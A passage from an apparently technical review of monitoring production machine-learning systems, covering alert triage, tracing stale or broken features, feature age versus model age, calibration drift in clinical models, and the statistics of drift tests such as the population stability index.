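At a large advertising company, new engineers tended to panic during their first two turns on call because they did not know where to look. The company now has them shadow an experienced colleague until they know the patterns. It was also building a model to reduce the number of alerts, based on how often engineers had acted on each kind. This could save a lot of time, but the model would reproduce the engineers' mistakes. If engineers routinely dismissed warnings about late tables because the scores looked normal, the model would learn to hide those warnings.

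In interviews by Shankar and colleagues, experienced engineers generally preferred to look through alerts themselves instead of silencing them. Even a false alarm can be informative to someone who knows how the system usually behaves. But most of this knowledge isn't written down. If an engineer sets limits for each feature by hand and then leaves, the next one can't tell which limits came from careful analysis and which were guesses. Five of the 18 engineers interviewed described this problem with data checks.

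The pipelines were often poorly documented too. At one small company, nobody touched some parts because they were already running and the developer who understood them had left. The engineer at the website-builder company worked with old, poorly documented models and had little idea what they should be doing. An engineer who doesn't know what a model's scores should look like has no reason to suspect odd ones, so quiet failures are very hard to spot. The engineer in cloud computing saw people write things down, but the team learned faster than it could document, and the documents tended to disappear.

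### From a shifted score to its cause

The focus groups best show what happens after someone takes an alert seriously. In six of the seven sessions, the main failures were faults in the data: tables that had not refreshed, wrong values, or features that were never filled in. Leest and colleagues also recorded which parts of the system each group monitored.

| Data that teams tracked | Sessions, out of seven |
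|---|---|
| Raw source tables | 2 |
| Stored feature tables | 3 |
| Features as the model receives them | 5 |
| Predictions | 6 |
| Actions taken on predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales | 4 |

Teams therefore monitored least near the start of the pipeline, where many of the faults began. The figures in the top two rows may be too low, because participants in four sessions said that data engineers usually handled those checks, and no data engineers were present. Still, the people responsible for the model mostly learned of a fault from its effects. One e-commerce team noticed that its model was processing far fewer requests than usual, and only then discovered that a feature was arriving empty.

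Engineers then locate the fault by working backwards through the pipeline. They might trace a drop in the churn scores to the weekly play count, then to the job that adds up plays, and then to the table of raw play records. In real pipelines the path is much longer, and features are often built from other features. In five sessions the teams had no systematic overview of these dependencies and relied on memory and searching by hand.

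The financial-technology team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in its model's false positives to a changed setting at the point where source data entered the system. The effects had passed through several stages before they reached the predictions. Of the seven teams, this was the only one whose monitoring the researchers classed as advanced, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the difficulty.

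Teams in the other two sessions had dependency graphs, or lineage diagrams. The tools that ran their pipeline jobs in the right order, dbt and Luigi, generated these automatically. When the number of samples fell at one of these organisations, a bank, the team followed the graph, checked each filter in turn and found the cause. Leest and colleagues write that such graphs dramatically reduce diagnosis time. This is plausible, but they did not time any searches, and the cause of the lost samples at the bank and a changed setting at another company may not have been equally hard to find.

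The second team with a graph, in e-commerce, still had an embarrassing failure. It had joined some tables and applied some filters, and it took a few months to notice that one filter was throwing away a quarter of the data. A graph makes a fault easier to find once somebody starts looking for it. To catch this one early, the team would have needed to count the rows before and after each filter and check whether the difference made sense.

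Once a team has located a fault, it has to explain the cause, usually by finding out what changed there around the time the fault began. Records of these changes tend to exist, because companies keep old versions of their code and settings. But a member of the financial-technology team said that nobody automatically matched these records with shifts in the data. An engineer who sees the scores jump on Tuesday has to think to look for a setting that changed on Monday. The engineers in the Cloudflare and broken-audio incidents had the same difficulty.

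### Deciding whether a change is bad

Sometimes a team finds no broken job and has to judge whether the change is a fault at all. Four of the groups split their data into segments such as countries or customer types. A national holiday should affect one country, whereas a broken job may affect all of them. In one incident, the financial-technology team saw predictions shift across all its segments, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. This suggested an internal fault, and an upstream system had in fact gone down. Comparing segments is only a rule of thumb, because a fault can also affect a single country, for example if a payment code changes its meaning there.

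Some teams had also written down limits for what they expected to see. At the e-commerce company with the faulty filter, about 5% of cases were normally positive. If the model suddenly predicted 20%, the team knew that something was wrong "with our population" or with the model, but could not tell which from the limit alone.

More often, teams asked their colleagues. Analysts know about marketing campaigns and supply problems that never appear in the pipeline's records, and business colleagues notice strange outputs. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", and in another session the monitoring tool was "an angry phone call". In five sessions, people relied largely on their own judgement to decide whether a result was correct, and they did not always agree. A data scientist might be satisfied if a model predicted 10% positives where the true rate was 10%, while a manager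 wanted the system to trigger a certain number of actions.

Researchers have proposed more formal methods for this part of the work, such as causal graphs that attribute a shift to a particular variable, or models of how known events affect the data. None of the 37 participants had these methods in production.

### Why alerts stall between teams

Participants in four of the sessions described gaps in monitoring that left alerts without enough context to act on. The gaps were worst where one team's part of the system met another's.

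Suppose the churn company's data team receives an alert that last night's play counts are late. Tables are often late, and the team cannot see the churn scores to tell whether this delay matters, so it leaves the problem until morning. Meanwhile, the modelling team receives an alert that the average score has moved. It cannot see the job that produces the play counts, and customers may really have changed, so it waits for another day of data. Together, the two alerts would be convincing evidence that late data had moved the scores, but each team sees only one and has a good reason to ignore it.

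A participant at a bank wanted data checks at every handover between stages. These checks would fill the gaps, but two of the groups already had too many false alarms from broad monitoring. The checks would also be difficult to agree on. At the financial-technology company, different teams managed decision rules before, after and between the models, and a participant said that everyone had realised they "cannot move anymore like this". A shared map of the dependencies would have to cover all those teams.

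The same company had found a partial remedy. It treated a shift as important only if several measurements moved together, for example if a feature had more missing values and the predictions had also changed. The participant who described this said it gave "a much cleaner signal". A few missing values in a feature that the model hardly uses will not move the predictions, and a seasonal change in the predictions does not usually create missing values. Requiring both therefore removes many harmless alerts. It also brings together the two kinds of evidence that separate teams tend to hold.

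A combined alert will miss faults that trigger only one of the signals. When its join fails, the churn service records zero plays rather than a missing value, so this combination would not trigger an alert however far the scores moved. The team would need a different combination for each kind of fault it could think of. The participants gave no figures for how many real faults their rule had missed, which they could hardly have known.

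These accounts of the boundary between modelling and data engineering teams come only from the modelling side. Data engineers might reply that modelling teams never tell them which of several thousand columns matter.

### Control traffic

At two of the groups, the financial-technology company and an e-commerce company, the companies' own actions affected the labels. To deal with this, both made predictions for a small part of their traffic without acting on them, much as Zinkevich suggests for spam filters. One participant called this part control traffic.

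Two others, an industrial-technology company and a bank, understood the problem but could not use this solution because of regulations or the losses it might cause. The industrial company instead asked customers whether an intervention had been appropriate. A customer who received no intervention has nothing to comment on, so this method can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, which were the errors the company considered costly.

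### How many teams monitor, and how long repairs take

The survey by Naveed and colleagues covers more people in less depth. Of the 91 respondents, 77% said they monitored their live machine-learning systems. That figure includes people who checked by hand (19% of all respondents) or relied on feedback from users (9%). Only 47% mainly used automated monitoring.

Naveed and colleagues also mention an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production were not monitored. The two results can both be true, because an engineer who monitors only two of ten models would still say yes when asked about monitoring. The samples also differ, and people who care about monitoring may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

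Sixteen percent of respondents said it took less than a day to identify and resolve a problem, 44% said one or two days, and about 40% said three days or more. The question covered every kind of problem with a live system, including slow responses and security breaches, so these figures aren't estimates for stale or corrupted features. An overloaded server is probably quicker to find than a filter that drops a quarter of the data. Respondents also may not have included the time before anyone noticed the problem. Measured that way, InMarket's renamed field would have been a quick repair, even though the counts were wrong for eleven days.

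Only 34% of respondents, about 31 people, answered the open question about monitoring challenges. Their most common complaint was the extra work and cost (40%), including false alarms, followed by complicated setup (31%) and the difficulty of connecting monitoring tools to existing systems (21%). Poor data and missing labels came last at 8%, which is two or three people if each person named one challenge. Naveed and colleagues conclude that data quality and missing labels were not a major concern, but this conflicts with the interviews, where late labels came first. The interviews are probably the better guide on this point, because two or three answers either way would have changed the survey result, and an interviewer can ask what someone does when labels are late.

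The survey can't show how often faults occur. About three-quarters of the people who monitored their systems had run into problems, compared with fewer than half of those who didn't monitor them. People who monitor may notice more problems, may have started monitoring after something went wrong, or may run larger systems where more can go wrong. The 38% of reported problems that concerned model performance are also hard to interpret because they include drift, badly formatted data and unusual cases that the model had never seen.

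Engineers can describe their own routines fairly well, including which alerts they open, whom they call and where they look first. When engineers at unconnected companies describe the same routine, it is probably common. Like the writers of post-mortems, they can't report faults they never noticed, and they are likely to remember dramatic faults better than others. None of the three studies measured the lost sales, wasted offers or bad decisions that the faults caused. Leest and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their participants' accounts against dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets. Those records could at least have shown how often the alerts fired, how many of them people opened, and how long the two-week search really took.

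## Measurements of how features, scores and models age

Several of the interviewed engineers believed that frequent retraining takes care of slow drift. Researchers can check this by measuring accuracy over time, as long as they track feature age and model age separately. *Feature age* is the time since the pipeline last computed a value, and *model age* is the time since engineers last trained the model. On 1 June, the churn service reads a play count that is eight days old because the nightly job has failed, while the model might be three months old. Restarting the job resets only the feature age, and retraining resets only the model age. The average score may creep upwards because of either kind of ageing or because customers are changing, so score drift must be measured separately.

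### Refreshing the features that cause the most error

A company with millions of customers often can't afford to recompute every feature whenever new data arrive. The obvious solution is round-robin, which goes through the customers in turn and so always refreshes the oldest value next. Wooders, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *RALF*, instead refresh the features that are causing the most prediction error. For each customer, their system adds up

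regret = Σ (error − e₀)

over all predictions since the last refresh, where e₀ is the average error straight after that refresh. Subtracting e₀ removes the mistakes that the model makes even with fresh data, and what remains is an estimate of the harm from staleness. When a processor is free, the system picks the customer with the largest total, recomputes her features from the latest data and sets the total back to zero.

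Suppose customer A's features are ten days old and customer B's are three days old. The model's error was 2 for both when the features were fresh. A has steady habits, so her error has been 2.1 every day since, and her regret is ten times 0.1, or 1. B's error has been 3, then 4, then 5, so B's regret is 1 + 2 + 3, or 6. Round-robin would refresh A first, but RALF would refresh B first.

In practice, Wooders and colleagues leave out e₀ and add up the raw errors, because they found the errors after a refresh to be small. In this example, the shortcut would pick A, with a total of 21 against 12. It therefore works only if fresh features leave little error. Otherwise, the system may refresh features for customers whom the model predicts badly even after a refresh.

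Their largest test replayed processor readings from 275,077 virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud at 1,000 times the normal speed. The system predicted each machine's next readings from features that described its trend and daily pattern. One refresh took 0.4 seconds, so refreshing every machine once would have taken 800 processor cores over two minutes, while new readings arrived every 0.3 seconds. RALF made almost exactly as many refreshes as round-robin, but its error was 13% lower on average, and between 2% and 32.7% lower at different points in the run. Its error was only 1% higher than with features that were always fresh. The saving in computing is less clear, because the paper reports both 61% fewer updates than constant freshness would need and 1.6 times fewer, which would be only 38%.

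In a smaller simulation with the same kind of data, predictions were better under RALF than under round-robin even though the features were older on average, so choosing the method with the lower average feature age would have led to worse predictions.

In a third test, on film ratings, the squared error was 1.12 with unlimited refreshing and 6.29 with none. New users start with very poor default features, so their first refresh helped a lot. Similarly, the stale user-ID features at the mobile-app company affected people who had recently signed up.

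RALF needs prompt feedback on prediction errors, and Wooders and colleagues assume that this feedback arrives before the next decision about what to refresh. A film service gets a rating soon after its prediction, but the churn service would have to wait 37 days to measure its error, and by then it should have refreshed the play count dozens of times.

### A day or two of delay in live systems

In *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last-mile Delivery Marketplace*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2025) traced a working system's loss of accuracy to the age of its features. They build the model that the delivery company DoorDash uses to predict whether a customer who sees a restaurant's ad will place an order. They measure it by *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, an order) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing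 gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A new model's AUC was about 4.3% worse in live use than in tests on stored data. The training data were three months old by then, so customers might have changed. To find out, the engineers scored the same model on several versions of the data. With features rebuilt afterwards from stored tables, the model beat the old model's live AUC by 2.50% on June data and by 2.45% on September data, so the three months had made almost no difference. With the September features exactly as the live system had served them, the new model was 1.80% worse than the old one, so nearly the whole gap came from differences between the served and rebuilt features.

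The pipeline took one to two days to deliver new values, and the nightly upload added and overwrote values without promptly removing old ones. If a customer had no orders in the latest window, for example, her old count could stay in the store.

One remedy left the live features as old as before and changed the training data to match. The engineers rebuilt the training features with delays of two, three or four days and chose the delay that best matched the live system, so the model could learn how much to rely on a two-day-old value. For the leftover values, which this could not fix, they began recording features as served and training on the records. Together the remedies cut the gap to 0.76%. Part of the original harm therefore came from training the model on fresher features than it received in production.

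This may explain why *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports so little harm from stale features at the Russian internet company Yandex. The system compresses a user's history of up to 8,192 events into a stored list of numbers. Its training histories stopped two days before each ad, because the live pipeline takes about that long. In live use, a smaller model also reads the user's most recent events.

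In the main tests by Ovchinnikov and colleagues, their model improved an existing click predictor by roughly 12 to 15 points on a scale based on prediction error. Using a stored history that was five days out of date reduced the improvement by 0.38 points, while using a model that was six months out of date reduced it by 3.40 points. They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the stored history very often.

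That conclusion is sensible for their own choices, but it compares five days of feature age with about 180 days of model age. Performance fell by 0.076 points per day with the stale history and about 0.019 with the old model, so a day of feature age did four times as much harm as a day of model age. A model can easily become six months old through neglect, whereas a feature usually gets that old only if something breaks. But if a feature job does stop for weeks, as in the mobile-app case, the five-day result is of little use for estimating the harm.

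Some recommenders are more sensitive. *SCaLRec* (2026) tested two existing systems on Foursquare data and found that their recommendations got steadily worse as user summaries aged, and faster when the list of candidate places was also old. Rajula isolates feature age more strictly by replacing the trained model with a fixed threshold rule, so the results can't show how much training on delayed data would reduce the damage.

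### How soon new data reach the model

Recommenders also learn a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each user or item and store it inside the model itself. The model can learn about a new video only after people have watched it. The delay before training data reach the live model is therefore part of model age, even though its effect is much like that of a stale feature.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that keeps training while it serves. It copies changed embeddings to the live model about once a minute. The weights shared by all users change more slowly, so the system copies them once a day.

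To test the value of updating a model quickly, researchers replayed seven days of ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and split the last two into equal pieces. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before training on it, so more pieces meant shorter delays between updates.

| Delay between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
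|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| About 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| About 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Most of the benefit came from updating at all. Shortening the interval from five hours to one added 0.12 points, and shortening it further to 30 minutes added only 0.02. This replay gives little reason to update more often than hourly, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible.

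In their seven-day live experiment on one of ByteDance's ad models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% compared with batch training, more than thirty times the relative gain in the replay. This may be because new ads and videos appear much faster at ByteDance than in the Criteo data, but the paper doesn't report how often the batch model received new data, so it is hard to know how much delay continuous training removed.

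Liu and colleagues also found that they could back up the model once a day with almost no loss of quality. They spread the model over about 1,000 machines and estimated that one fails every ten days. Each failure loses one day of learning about 15,000 of the 15 million users, while the rest of the model stays up to date. The finding therefore doesn't show that a model can be a day old throughout without losing quality.

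### How models decline when nobody retrains them

Vela, Sharp and colleagues found in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022) that 91% of the models they tested got worse over time, which is the best-known figure on model age. They used 32 datasets: delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four kinds of model on each dataset (ridge regression, random forest, boosted trees and a neural network), for a total of 128 pairs of model and dataset.

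For each pair, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they trained the model on the year before a random start date and tested it on data from a random number of days after that date. They then divided the squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled. Because the start dates were random, one unusually difficult year could not produce the whole effect.

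The decline took several forms:

- In some pairs the error grew slowly, at most in a straight line, and sometimes recovered for a while.
- In others it stayed low for a long time and then shot up. One neural network worked well for about a year before this happened, while ridge regression on the same data stayed accurate for years.
- Some models kept a reasonable typical error, but the gap between their good and bad runs widened.
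- Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, even for predictions less than an hour ahead. A neural network for the weather had stronger seasonal swings when it had trained on three months of data instead of a full year.

Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted. They go too far in concluding that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which data drift can trigger but not fully explain. A trained model is a fixed formula, so its expected error can change only if the features, the outcomes or the link between them change. The study does show that such changes can be hard to see in the data, and that some models tolerate them far better than others. For example, a random forest that predicts share prices averages outcomes it has already seen, so it can never predict a price above the highest one in its training year, however smoothly the price rises.

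We also can't infer much from the 91% about a model that is retrained every day. It is the share of pairs that got worse at some point over months or years, and the study doesn't give the increase in error that counted as getting worse. The typical ratio right after training was close to 1, and a model retrained daily stays near that point on the curve. With daily retraining, the neural network that failed after a year would never have reached the age at which it failed.

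Late labels weaken this defence, since even nightly retraining would leave the churn model 37 days behind. A sudden change could also hurt a two-day-old model, and the study deliberately screened out such changes.

### What more frequent retraining gains

If the 3.40-point loss in the Yandex figures built up evenly over six months, a model retrained every month would be 15 days old on average and lose roughly 0.28 points. Daily retraining would reduce this loss to about 0.01 points. Going from quarterly to monthly retraining would gain about twice as much as going from monthly to daily, with far fewer extra training runs.

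*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of worse predictions over a chosen period. In the simplest case, each retraining costs c, and each day of model age adds k to the daily cost of mistakes. Retraining every T days then costs on average

c/T + kT/2

per day, which is lowest when T = √(2c/k). If retraining costs $1,000 and each day of age adds $20 a day in mistakes, the best interval is ten days. Daily retraining would cost five times as much in total.

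The formula assumes a steady decline, but several of the patterns that Vela and colleagues found are not steady. A model that works for a year and then fails within weeks needs no retraining for most of that time, then needs it urgently. The method in *When to retrain a machine learning model* therefore forecasts future performance and revises the forecast as new results come in, which again requires labels.

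### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A model can keep ranking customers correctly while its probabilities become wrong. *Calibration* is how closely scores match the rate at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the customers with a score of 0.6 cancel. Suppose the churn service improves its catalogue and every customer becomes half as likely to cancel. The model would still rank customers correctly, but only about 30% of those with a score of 0.6 would cancel.

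| Score | Customers | Expected to leave | Left last year | Left this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 75 |

The high scorers are still six times as likely to leave as the others, and AUC falls only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66. But the service sends half-price offers to everyone who scores above 0.5, on the assumption that most of them would otherwise leave, and now only 30% would. An alert for score drift would not fire, because the scores have not changed.

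Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, studied models that predict whether hospital patients will develop sudden kidney damage. The models were trained on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and then made predictions for patients up to 2012. AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. This account of the results comes from the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023).

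EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues report data on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37, but AUC showed no lasting decline. The predictions probably rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. A drift alert would have correctly flagged the change in patients, but it could not have shown that surgery had also become safer.

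The type of model may affect how it ages, but the evidence conflicts, so every type needs checking. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compares seven methods and reports that random forests and neural networks drifted less than most of the regressions. A 2025 review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while the predictions of random forests and boosted trees became too extreme.

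Poor calibration does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium across several hospitals. AUC stayed stable. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the models remained just as useful for clinical decisions. For example, if a doctor acts only when the predicted risk is at least 0.3, a change from 0.02 to 0.04 does not affect the decision.

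### Four hospital models over two years

More recent data confirm that calibration often deteriorates first, but they are less reassuring about ranking. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The study measures calibration partly by a *slope*, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if the scores are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and no other error, a score of 0.9 should be about 0.82, and a score of 0.1 about 0.18.

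| What the model predicts | AUC before launch | AUC after six months or more | Slope before launch | Slope after six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, AUC for the intensive-care and sepsis models fell by only 0.01, while their slopes fell by 0.13. Someone monitoring only AUC would have noticed the decline late. The scan model's AUC, by contrast, fell by 0.03 in the same period and ended up falling the most.

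Kopanitsa also compared the monthly slopes with missing inputs, late data and changes in patients' demographics. Calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42. Late data was associated with worse calibration in three of the four models. Demographic changes were only weakly associated with calibration, with coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06. The missing inputs were mostly data such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, so much of the apparent ageing of the models may have been a problem with their data supply.

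This is an association in four models with at most two dozen monthly values each. Missing data rose in the same months that calibration fell, but many other things could have changed then too. The staff may also have learned to act on the scores and prevented some of the predicted outcomes.

### Why a falling line doesn't identify its cause

All the kidney models were trained on data from patients in 2003. By 2008 the models were five years old, but outcomes for that year's patients may also have been harder to predict. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train a new model on recent patients and test both models on the same people. If the new model did no better, age would not be the problem. Vela and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty by using random start dates, but a company with one live model can't do the same because it has only one start date.

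Even when retraining restores a model's performance, it doesn't show why the performance declined. For example, a churn model may get worse because some payment codes have changed meaning. A new model trained on the altered codes may do well again because it learns the new meanings. A chart of performance would look the same if the old model had instead needed data on newer customers.

Changes in how data are recorded can be large without anyone noticing. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on who examined them. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. If a clinic replaced half its staff, this feature could shift even if the patients stayed the same. The recorded outcome can shift in the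 same way. Doctors diagnose kidney injury largely from blood tests, so a hospital that orders fewer tests will find fewer injuries, which could in principle explain part of a fall from 7.7% to 6.2%.

DoorDash could rule out a change in its customers because it had kept the feature values served to the model and could also rebuild them from stored tables. Comparing the two exposes faults that arise between the tables and the model, such as a late upload, but not changes in how people fill in the tables, because those would appear in both versions.

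## Theory: what an alert can and cannot tell

Unlike DoorDash, a team still waiting for labels has to rely mostly on drift alerts. More data or better thresholds can fix some of the weaknesses of these alerts, but not the main one, which is that unlabeled data don't determine how accurate a model is.

### Tiny changes in large windows

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of the monitors that fired for every column when the mobile app lost its sound, compares cumulative distributions. For weekly plays, F(x) is the share of customers with x plays or fewer. The test statistic is the largest gap between the reference curve and the current one:

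D = max |F_ref(x) − F_now(x)|

Some gap is normal because two random samples from the same population differ by chance. If nothing has changed and each window has n rows, D exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n) only about 5% of the time. Statisticians call a gap above this limit significant at the 5% level.

| Rows in each window | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

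With a million customers in each window, an alert fires if the share with no plays rises from 10% to 10.2%. The change is almost certainly real, but it involves one customer in 500 and would hardly affect the model's accuracy.

Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give a similar example from banking. A lender builds a model on 100,000 customers, half of them men, and later finds that 50.5% of another 100,000 are men. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed, is 0.15%. They expect most practitioners to agree that such a change doesn't matter. (Their calculation treats the original 50% as exact. Allowing for random error in both samples gives about 2.5%, which is still significant at the 5% level.)

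A p-value concerns only whether two populations differ at all. Real populations nearly always differ at least slightly, so a test on enough rows will nearly always trigger an alert.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use a measure of the size of the change instead. The *population stability index*, or PSI, sorts scores or feature values into bins and compares the share in each bin now (a) with the share in the reference window (e):

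PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

Suppose the churn service sorts its scores into three bands.

| Score band | Reference | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The high band has grown by half, so if everyone in it gets an offer, the service is sending 50% more offers than before. Yet by the usual rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 counts as stable.

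Other measures can lead to different conclusions from the same figures. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is 0.10, which is statistically significant once each window has about 370 customers. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an average *effect size*, which divides the change in each bin by that bin's standard deviation and doesn't depend on the number of rows. Here it is 0.15, above their suggested threshold of 0.1 for a practically important change. They chose that threshold from simulated examples, so it is also a rule of thumb.

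The PSI also depends on the choice of bins. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (Du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example in which ten bins of 10% each change to 5%, 15%, 5%, 15% and so on. The PSI is 0.275, high enough to reject the model. If neighbouring bins are merged, there are five bins of 20% each both before and after the change, and the PSI falls to zero. A bin that is empty in one of the two windows makes the index infinite, unless the software skips it or fills in a small number.

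### Where the thresholds come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index (PSI) and its thresholds to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring. In an example from that work, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not connect these thresholds to a statistical test or to any particular loss of accuracy.

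Pruitt (2010), in *The Applied Use of Population Stability Index (PSI) in SAS® Enterprise Miner™*, shows how such numbers spread. Auditors from the US Federal Reserve had asked the card issuer PREMIER Bankcard how it checked that the components of its models remained stable. A colleague of Pruitt's asked the software company SAS for help, and an employee there sent code for the index. The notes with the code say that the bank's cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 "sound like what I usually hear". They give the employee's liking for the word "decile" as the reason for using ten bins.

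Some monitoring tools use 0.2 as the upper threshold instead. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* calls 0.1 a moderate difference and 0.2 a severe one, but doesn't derive either threshold. It also warns that PSI tends to increase with sample size. This seems backwards, because random noise adds less to the index as the sample grows.

Statisticians mostly criticize the thresholds. Yurdakul (2018) objects in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use them without regard to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) write in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* that the thresholds were "never derived from any statistical model".

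PSI does have a statistical threshold. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are exact, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, which depends only on the number of bins. With ten bins, PSI exceeds about 16.9/n by chance only 5% of the time. This threshold is 0.017 for 1,000 customers and 0.000017 for a million. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million stable populations at each of four sample sizes, from 1,000 to a million customers, and PSI never reached 0.1.

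Very small samples have the opposite problem. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 customers with ten bins and no change in the population, and PSI still reached 0.25 in 24% of cases. They also argue that the rule misses real changes in large samples, because a population with a true PSI of 0.1 almost never reached 0.25 with 500 customers. This argument is less convincing, because the index was probably close to its true value in those cases and would have prompted an investigation under Lewis's rule.

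Burakov and Sudjianto suggest reporting the index with a margin of error. For the three score bands above, their formula gives 0.063 ± 0.070 with 100 customers in each window and 0.063 ± 0.022 with 1,000. Only the second range excludes zero. They apply this to weekly loan applications in 2020, where PSI jumped in April because lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in one week. With ten bins, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.11 in a sample that small. They recommend waiting out such a spike and investigating a lasting rise if its range excludes zero.

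This helps in weeks with few records, but in a large window the margin of error around even a trivial change excludes zero. Pruitt's paper includes two real samples of about three million records each. The PSI between them works out to about 0.013, so Lewis's rule would require no action, yet the chi-square statistic is more than a thousand times the 5% critical value.

A better test would ignore changes smaller than a tolerance that the company chooses. Potgieter and colleagues design one, with a tolerance for how far the share in any bin may move, but their recommended formula makes the tolerance shrink as the sample grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal bins, the model comes under closer watch when bins that should hold 500 people are off by about 15. With a million borrowers, the tolerance would be a tenth as large in percentage terms, so the test would again flag trivial changes. A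 fixed tolerance would avoid this, but the company would have to decide how large to make it. Minitab sensibly advises adjusting thresholds according to how well they correspond to the model's performance, which requires labels from several past shifts.

### A thousand features and a rare fault

Suppose the churn model has 1,000 features, and the monitoring software tests each one every day at the 1% level. Even if nothing changes, an average of ten features a day will trigger an alert. If the features are independent, about one day in 23,000 will have no alerts. In practice features are related (plays last week and plays last month move together), so false alerts come in clusters. The average is still ten, but there may be none on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, which looks much like a broken pipeline.

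The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 1% among the 1,000 tests, so each test uses a level of 0.001%. The chance of any false alert on a given day is then at most 1%. With 1,000 rows in each window, the gap needed for an alert rises from 0.073 to 0.11, so the monitor will miss more real faults. With a million rows, the gap rises only from 0.0023 to 0.0035. If the share of customers with no plays were 10.2%, it would no longer trigger an alert, but a share of 10.4% would. The correction removes chance alerts, but most alerts in very large windows come from real changes too small to matter. Shankar and Parameswaran ask what anyone is supposed to do on learning that a few features out of thousands show statistically significant changes.

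Even a single, well-designed alert can be wrong most of the time if harmful faults are rare. Suppose such faults occur on 2% of days, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also fires on 10% of the other days. Over 1,000 days:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fault | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No harmful fault | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alert days have a harmful fault, so alert precision is about 16%. The alert is still informative, because the probability of a harmful fault is about 16% on an alert day, compared with 2% across all days. A team that ignores the alert will miss 18 of the 20 faults.

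Catching every fault would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 27%. To reach 50%, the monitor would have to fire on fewer than 2% of the harmless days. The financial-technology team in the focus groups acted only when several measurements moved together, which is another way to raise precision. If the churn team had two monitors like this one with independent errors, and acted only when both fired, precision would rise to 62% but the share of faults caught would fall to 81%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real monitors are rarely independent. A sale or a holiday, for example, can set off both.

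### A large shift can help the model

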